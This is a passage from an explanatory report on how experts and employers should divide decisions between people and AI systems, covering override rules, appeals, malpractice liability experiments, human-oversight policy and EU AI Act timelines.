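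Both readings fit the model, in which a worse AI can be preferable when people's effort still matters, but a good enough AI should decide on its own. Collins also doubts that the small difference between the two AI groups would replicate. The recruiters read differently worded descriptions of the two systems, so the wording might have affected them more than the stated accuracy.

### Choosing which cases to automate

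An employer doesn't have to give every case to the same decision-maker. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which cases an AI should decide alone. Their method needs an AI with calibrated probabilities, meaning that statements it rates 80% likely to be true are true 80% of the time. If x is that probability, the AI alone will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be how often people are right when they see x. The AI should decide alone whenever

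max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The economists first measured V(x), people's accuracy when the AI gives a probability of x, by having 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web. When the AI put the chance at 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, and people were right 62% of the time. At 24%, people were right about 73% of the time, but always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time. The estimated accuracy of people and the AI was equal at 33% and 69%, so people should decide when the AI's probability falls between those values, and the AI should decide when it falls outside them.

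A second experiment with new participants tested this rule.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Almost all the improvement over the AI alone came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The chest X-ray results also supported dividing cases, but the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers were mainly too sure of their own findings.

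People tried less hard when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But the economists found that, on this task, the lost effort did too little harm to justify giving people less informative predictions.

People add less when the AI is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V(x) to predict results with web search and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. People would decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The best division of cases would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point, down from 2.3 points. Even that may overstate what people add, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by the newer model that the economists checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test.

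These participants were ordinary people with a search engine. A nurse who can examine the patient has more to add, which would raise V(x) and reduce the share of cases that the AI should decide alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related point about people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If the person and the AI have nearly the same information, the AI should decide alone as soon as it becomes more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps less, the AI should decide alone only when it is more accurate by some margin. By this reasoning, a radiologist who has only the X-ray that the AI has read has a weaker claim to the final decision than a nurse who can examine the patient.

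### Do people and AI do better together?

In a 2024 meta-analysis based mostly on older kinds of AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This contradicts the common assumption among employers that an expert with an AI will beat either alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier study. The results are in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

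| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The negative figures measure how much performance is lost when experts and AI are combined badly. A trial that only compares experts with and without AI would miss this loss, because the AI can help the experts and still do better without them. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second row is based on much less evidence than the first.

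Results also varied widely. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the fact-checking results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways too. An average loss does not rule out gains for experts who know something the AI does not, particularly as people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did.

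### Should an expert set her own reasons aside?

Philosophers have long asked whether you should add an expert's verdict to your own reasons or let it replace them. Linda Zagzebski defended replacement, a view called preemptionism. The simplest argument for it is that if the expert is right more often than you, mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against setting aside one's own reasons in favor of an AI's verdict. People may wrongly assume that a system with a good record has already considered what they know. Many systems also give a verdict without usable reasons, so a doctor who sets her own aside has none left to help her understand the diagnosis. An AI may also show none of the hesitation that would warn her when a human colleague was unsure.

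Lange would have experts treat an AI's output as a strong reason among others. They should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four circumstances:

- The case is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The expert has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

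The dialysis catheter in the sepsis case is an example of the last. Some philosophers reject the comparison between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, which is about laypeople and human experts, offers the strongest reply to Lange. If an expert has considered all your evidence and is better at weighing it, adding your evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice, and any resulting change moves you away from the better-reasoned answer. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on an object. However vividly red the object looks, its appearance is no longer evidence of its colour. Similarly, feeling certain that the expert is wrong is no reason to reject the verdict.

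But Grundmann's argument covers only evidence that the expert also has, questions within the expert's field, and evidence that supports a single rational answer. Both philosophers would therefore let a nurse act on the presence of a catheter that the software had not considered. They disagree about what to do with evidence that the person and the system share.

Full deference to a more accurate AI system is too strong as a general rule for professionals. Two good readers of the same X-ray can make different mistakes, so each can help correct the other. In the chest X-ray experiment, an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading would have outperformed the AI alone. A better track record therefore doesn't by itself justify full deference, because adding a less accurate opinion can raise accuracy if the opinions are weighted correctly.

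But real experts seldom get the weights right. Bishop and Trout's *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* describes experts who accept that a formula is right more often than they are, but depart from it whenever they think they have found an exception. Poor feedback keeps them confident. A philosopher who interviews job candidates sees that the colleagues he hired are impressive, but he never learns whether he would have hired better ones without interviews. The practical case for deference is therefore stronger than the philosophical one. An expert should override the system only when she can point to something it lacks, unless she has a good record of catching its errors from evidence they both have.

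### Loss of skill

An expert who always defers may lose the ability to notice when she shouldn't. Lange argues that his approach protects experts' skills because they must keep looking for reasons not to defer. He offers no data, and people who defer by default may stop looking.

The most discussed evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths, and in 22.4% of those performed without the AI afterwards (Budzyń et al., 2025). The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study compared different patients at different times. Critics pointed out that the doctors' workload had also risen, and busy doctors can miss more adenomas even if their skill hasn't declined.

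The meta-analyses cannot settle the question, because they measure performance on a task and not how people's abilities change over the years. Until there is better evidence, a hospital could have doctors record their own answer on some cases before they see the AI's. They would get practice, and the AI could still catch what they missed. The hospital would also learn how accurate its doctors are without help, which it needs to know to decide who should have the last word.

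### Rules for overriding

In the 1,000 cases described earlier, the system is right 900 times, the expert is right 850 times and they disagree 150 times. If the expert may override the system freely, and does so 60 times but is right in only 24, she adds 24 correct decisions and loses 36. The total is then 888, compared with 900 if she had never intervened.

Now suppose her employer requires a written reason for each override, naming something the system did not take into account. She drops 30 of her overrides, 26 of which would have been wrong. Of the 30 she keeps, 20 are right, so the total rises to 910.

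| Rule | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Free overrides | 60 | 24 | 36 | 888 |
| Written reason, mostly stops bad overrides | 30 | 20 | 10 | 910 |
| Written reason, stops good and bad overrides equally | 30 | 12 | 18 | 894 |

The increase to 910 is an assumption. If the requirement stopped good and bad overrides in equal proportion, the total would be only 894. That would still be better than allowing unrestricted overrides, but the employer would do better to ban overrides.

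None of the studies in the eight cases tested a rule that experts must give a written reason for overriding the AI, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Such a rule might have helped with the weaker bail judges, who let unrelated cases affect their decisions and could hardly have written that down as a reason. But people can also invent a respectable reason for a hunch. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows in a model that people may rationally accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, if working it out takes too much effort. Writing a reason adds to that effort and could discourage good overrides. The paper instead proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions. A written reason should therefore be short, and in an emergency the expert should be able to give it afterwards.

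The best evidence supports making the AI's decisions binding within a set range. In the fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide when it was confident raised accuracy to 74.9%, from 72.3% when people were shown its probability in every case. This could fail elsewhere if the AI's stated confidence does not match its accuracy on the employer's own cases, or if experts have private information about cases in the binding range. For example, a sepsis model could be confident and correct about the infection but lack the information that the patient cannot clear fluids. The employer should also keep sending experts a random sample of the cases that the AI would decide alone. Without that check, the employer might not notice that the system had become less accurate.

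A cap on overrides would force the expert to choose which cases to override. If she used 30 permitted overrides on the same cases as in the 910 example, the cap would work as well as requiring a written reason. But she sees cases one at a time, and she may have used up her allowance by the time the patient with the catheter arrives. That risk is acceptable in baseball, where most calls matter little, but not in a hospital. A limit on departures from a prediction can also turn it into an instruction, as naviHealth's 1% target shows. An unusually high number of overrides is a good reason to review them, but not to forbid more.

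Employers could instead give override rights only to experts whose past overrides turned out well. The bail study makes this appealing, because about one judge in ten beat the algorithm and credentials did not identify them. But collecting enough evidence is difficult. Over 100 overrides, chance typically moves the share that are right by about 5 percentage points. That makes 100 overrides barely enough to distinguish an expert who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, which is the break-even point when all errors are equally serious. An expert who overrides 30 of every 1,000 cases would need more than 3,300 cases to reach 100 overrides. In jobs like a bail judge's, she would need even more, because the outcomes of some overrides stay unknown.

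Records become useful sooner if the employer pools them by type of case, as the car-parts retailer could do by product. A hospital could combine several hundred overrides of sepsis alerts from all its wards. If nurses had usually been right about dialysis patients and usually wrong about everyone else, the hospital could let any nurse refuse fluids for a dialysis patient but ask for a second opinion in other cases.

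## What the cases show about appeals and accountability

Overrides, appeals and accountability are separate matters, and an organisation can handle one well and the others badly. A nurse who refuses to act on a sepsis alert overrides the system. If she follows the alert and the patient objects to the treatment, he can appeal by asking someone else to review it. If the treatment harms him, a court may have to decide who pays, and the hospital may decide whether to discipline her. According to journalists, naviHealth's care coordinators risked dismissal if they departed from the software's estimates, yet their patients could appeal. Pilots may override a collision alarm only in rare circumstances and have no time to appeal, but investigators can still blame them afterwards.

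### Appeals compared

The table covers four decisions that the person affected could ask someone else to change. It leaves out the nurse who phones a doctor about an alert, because she is asking for permission to override it.

| Decision | Who may appeal | Time | Cost of appealing | Who reviews it | What success changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umpire's call in baseball | Batter, pitcher or catcher | 15 to 20 seconds | A lost challenge if the umpire was right | The tracking system | One call |
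| Insurer stops paying for a nursing home | Patient or provider | More than a year for Frances Walter | Leaving, or paying for care in the meantime | The insurer, then outside reviewers | One patient's payment |
| Platform blocks a driver | The driver | Two weeks for a written reply, where the EU directive is in force | Lost income in the meantime | The platform | One account, or compensation |
| Houston dismisses a teacher over her score | The teacher | Three years for the union's lawsuit | Legal fees | A hearing officer or a court | The lawsuit ended dismissals over scores that teachers could not check |

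The least important decision in these cases has the fastest and cheapest appeal, because the reviewer can check a camera. An insurer's reviewer has to judge how a patient would cope at home, which takes longer, and a patient who has to pay for her own care while she waits may drop the appeal. If the insurer had to keep paying until the review ended, it would have a reason to finish quickly, but it would also pay for some stays that should have ended.

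Insurers' frequent reversals of their own nursing-home denials suggest that self-review can correct mistakes, but only for the minority who ask.

Most successful appeals also leave the system unchanged. Suppose a platform's software flags 40 drivers for taking a long detour on the night the police closed a bridge. One of them appeals, explains the closure and gets her account back. The platform now knows enough to clear the other 39, but someone has to look for them. A rule requiring a search for similar cases after every successful appeal would let one driver's appeal help all 40.

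Larger changes usually followed a lawsuit or a public failure. ICAO rewrote its procedures after the Überlingen collision, and Wimbledon removed operators' ability to turn off ball tracking after Pavlyuchenkova's match.

### Blame and the person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that people may blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises her idea as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the aircraft does.

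Überlingen partly fits the idea. The investigators named the Zurich controller's failure to notice the conflict as an immediate cause, but also criticised his working conditions. Blaming the controller drew attention away from the organisations that had left him without support, but it did not hide a fault in the technology, because the collision alarm had worked.

At Wimbledon, Pavlyuchenkova blamed the chair umpire for a failure that the operators had caused, although he could have called the ball out himself.

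In other cases, the organisation took the blame. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not the staff who reviewed its fraud flags, and the Lokken family sued UnitedHealth. A system can also protect the person who uses it, as when a recommendation to release a defendant shields a bail judge from criticism. Elish's idea seems to fit best when harm is sudden and one identifiable person was on duty, and less well when the harm comes from a policy that affects thousands of people.

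### How mock jurors judge doctors

Patients can sue doctors, so a jury's view of AI may affect whether doctors follow it. Legal scholars had argued that following an AI's unusual advice would increase a doctor's liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested this claim with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

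When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* explains that participants gave doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, so a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice got credit only for providing standard care.

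Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage the use of AI and may encourage it. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer still advised doctors not to follow the AI when they strongly believe it is wrong, because overriding it could prevent harm. That advice is sensible for protecting patients, but it may leave a doctor liable if she turns out to be wrong.

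A newer experiment found a risk for radiologists who disagree with AI. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by the radiology software company AZmed, describes the design. Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a story in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The five versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein saying that missing something the AI flagged could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

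2 Minute Medicine reports that participants were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The figures they saw included the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's positive findings that are mistaken. If 80 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time may assume it is usually right.

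The way the radiologist works also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist when he or she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the experiment shows that a second review looks more careful but doesn't test whether it catches more bleeds. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, said hospitals could use such results to choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. A hospital might then pay for extra reviews that protect it in court but do little for patients.

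These experiments show how people react to a short story. In a real trial, jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

### How liability can change a doctor's decision

Suppose that wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it would do equal harm and lead to equal damages. The best threshold for the patient is then 50%, meaning the doctor overrides the AI when she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 50%. But suppose juries would find against her in 75% of cases where she wrongly overrode the AI and in only 50% where she wrongly followed it. If she considers only her own legal risk, her threshold rises to 60%, from the rule p > C / (C + B) with C = 75 and B = 50.

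The pressure is greater when the AI flags a possible cancer that she thinks is harmless. Ordering a needless scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than missing a tumour, so she may order the scan even when she is nearly certain that the AI is wrong.

Liability could also lead doctors to avoid AI. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor who can use AI to reduce her uncertainty about a patient, but using it also changes her liability if something goes wrong. Bernstein's results suggest that when software flags a tumour, the flag becomes evidence against a radiologist who misses it. She can avoid creating that evidence by leaving the software off. Fear of liability could therefore make her reluctant both to use a good system and to contradict it once she has.

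Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that the law could eventually require doctors to defer to AI. Under malpractice law, doctors must meet a standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would do. If AI became demonstrably better at diagnosis, courts could treat failing to use it as negligence. Doctors would then come under pressure to leave diagnosis to AI. Over time, medical records would consist mostly of the AI's own diagnoses, which doctors would find harder to check. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed changing the liability rules to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

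Courts do not yet have strong grounds for such a requirement. AI has outperformed doctors on written cases, but the randomised trial in Kenya found no significant improvement in patients' short-term outcomes. Patients would also lose out under the proposed solution if the law required a doctor's involvement in cases where the AI does better alone.

### Does human oversight fix a bad system?

Many governments rely on human oversight to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and lets them blame frontline staff for the errors. Houston's school district, for example, defended using secret scores partly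 by saying that a hearing officer could disregard them.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Dane County judge and Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, both had information that the software may have lacked. Their cases support oversight by people who can get information the system lacks, but not asking someone to approve a score without any other information.

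Courts can also require evidence that oversight is real, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's reviewers. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against laws that only require a person to be present.

His proposal could also delay useful systems. If a sepsis tool saves lives, patients may die while an agency waits for approval. But the FAA's rapid expansion of SMART shows the risk of moving too quickly.

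Human review remains popular with lawmakers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI. The economist Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see it as "a panacea".

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, rather than merely be present. Developers must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

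Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, it does not expressly protect a worker from discipline for overriding the system.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not give a right to appeal. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some decisions, but only fully automated ones. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026)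 that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes this largely to delays in technical standards and guidance.

| Rule | Listed uses, such as hiring | Regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, oversight by design | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
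| Article 26, duties of organisations using the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation | Formally 2 August 2026 | Does not apply unless the system is also used for a listed purpose |

It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 will take effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) states that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have little practical effect until December 2027.

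Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without meeting the new oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

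### Remedies

Making the organisation liable puts the cost on whoever sets the alert threshold, the workload and the penalties for overriding the AI. This matters in medicine. Shefali Patil, a management professor, said in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* that AI is shifting liability onto doctors, who must interpret technology its creators cannot fully explain.

Liability is a weak deterrent when few people sue. Suppose that wrongly ending a nursing-home stay saves an insurer $3,000 and does the patient $10,000 of harm. The insurer would lose money if every patient sued and recovered the full amount, but if only one in 50 did, it would expect to pay $200 per case and still gain $2,800. A regulator's fine can make up for the missing lawsuits because it does not depend on how many people sue.

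The amount of liability matters too. *AI Bias Liability* models what happens when doctors face liability for using AI that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients. A small increase in liability makes doctors use the AI less for those patients. A larger one can lead the developer to improve its accuracy for them, which may restore its use. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a modest penalty could reduce these patients' access to AI without making the AI better.

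A liable organisation might also order its staff to follow the system, because an override that goes wrong is hard to defend in court. Workers therefore need protection from discipline when they override for a stated, relevant reason, even if they are wrong. The protection should also cover those who reasonably follow the system. Otherwise, workers who fear punishment only for accepting bad advice will override too often, as the IT veterans in Allen and Choudhury's study seem to have done.

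A log of every disagreement would help to distinguish good overrides from bad ones. It should record the system's output, the worker's decision and reason, and what happened later. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Frances Walter waited more than a year for a ruling on her care. Organisations should therefore keep the disagreement log for at least as long as a typical dispute lasts. However, this log would miss cases in which the worker and the system make the same mistake, which happened in 50 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example.

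An independent audit of a random sample, like the inspector general's review of insurers' denials, can find those shared mistakes if the auditors have the access they need. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) points out that trade-secret protection and weak open-records laws can hide flaws in the algorithms that companies sell to governments, and proposes regulation by independent state and local agencies.

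A small audit can be enough to estimate how many of an insurer's denials are wrong. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen denials and judged 13% of them wrong, the true share of wrong denials would probably be between 10% and 16%. The doctors wouldn't need to see the software's code.
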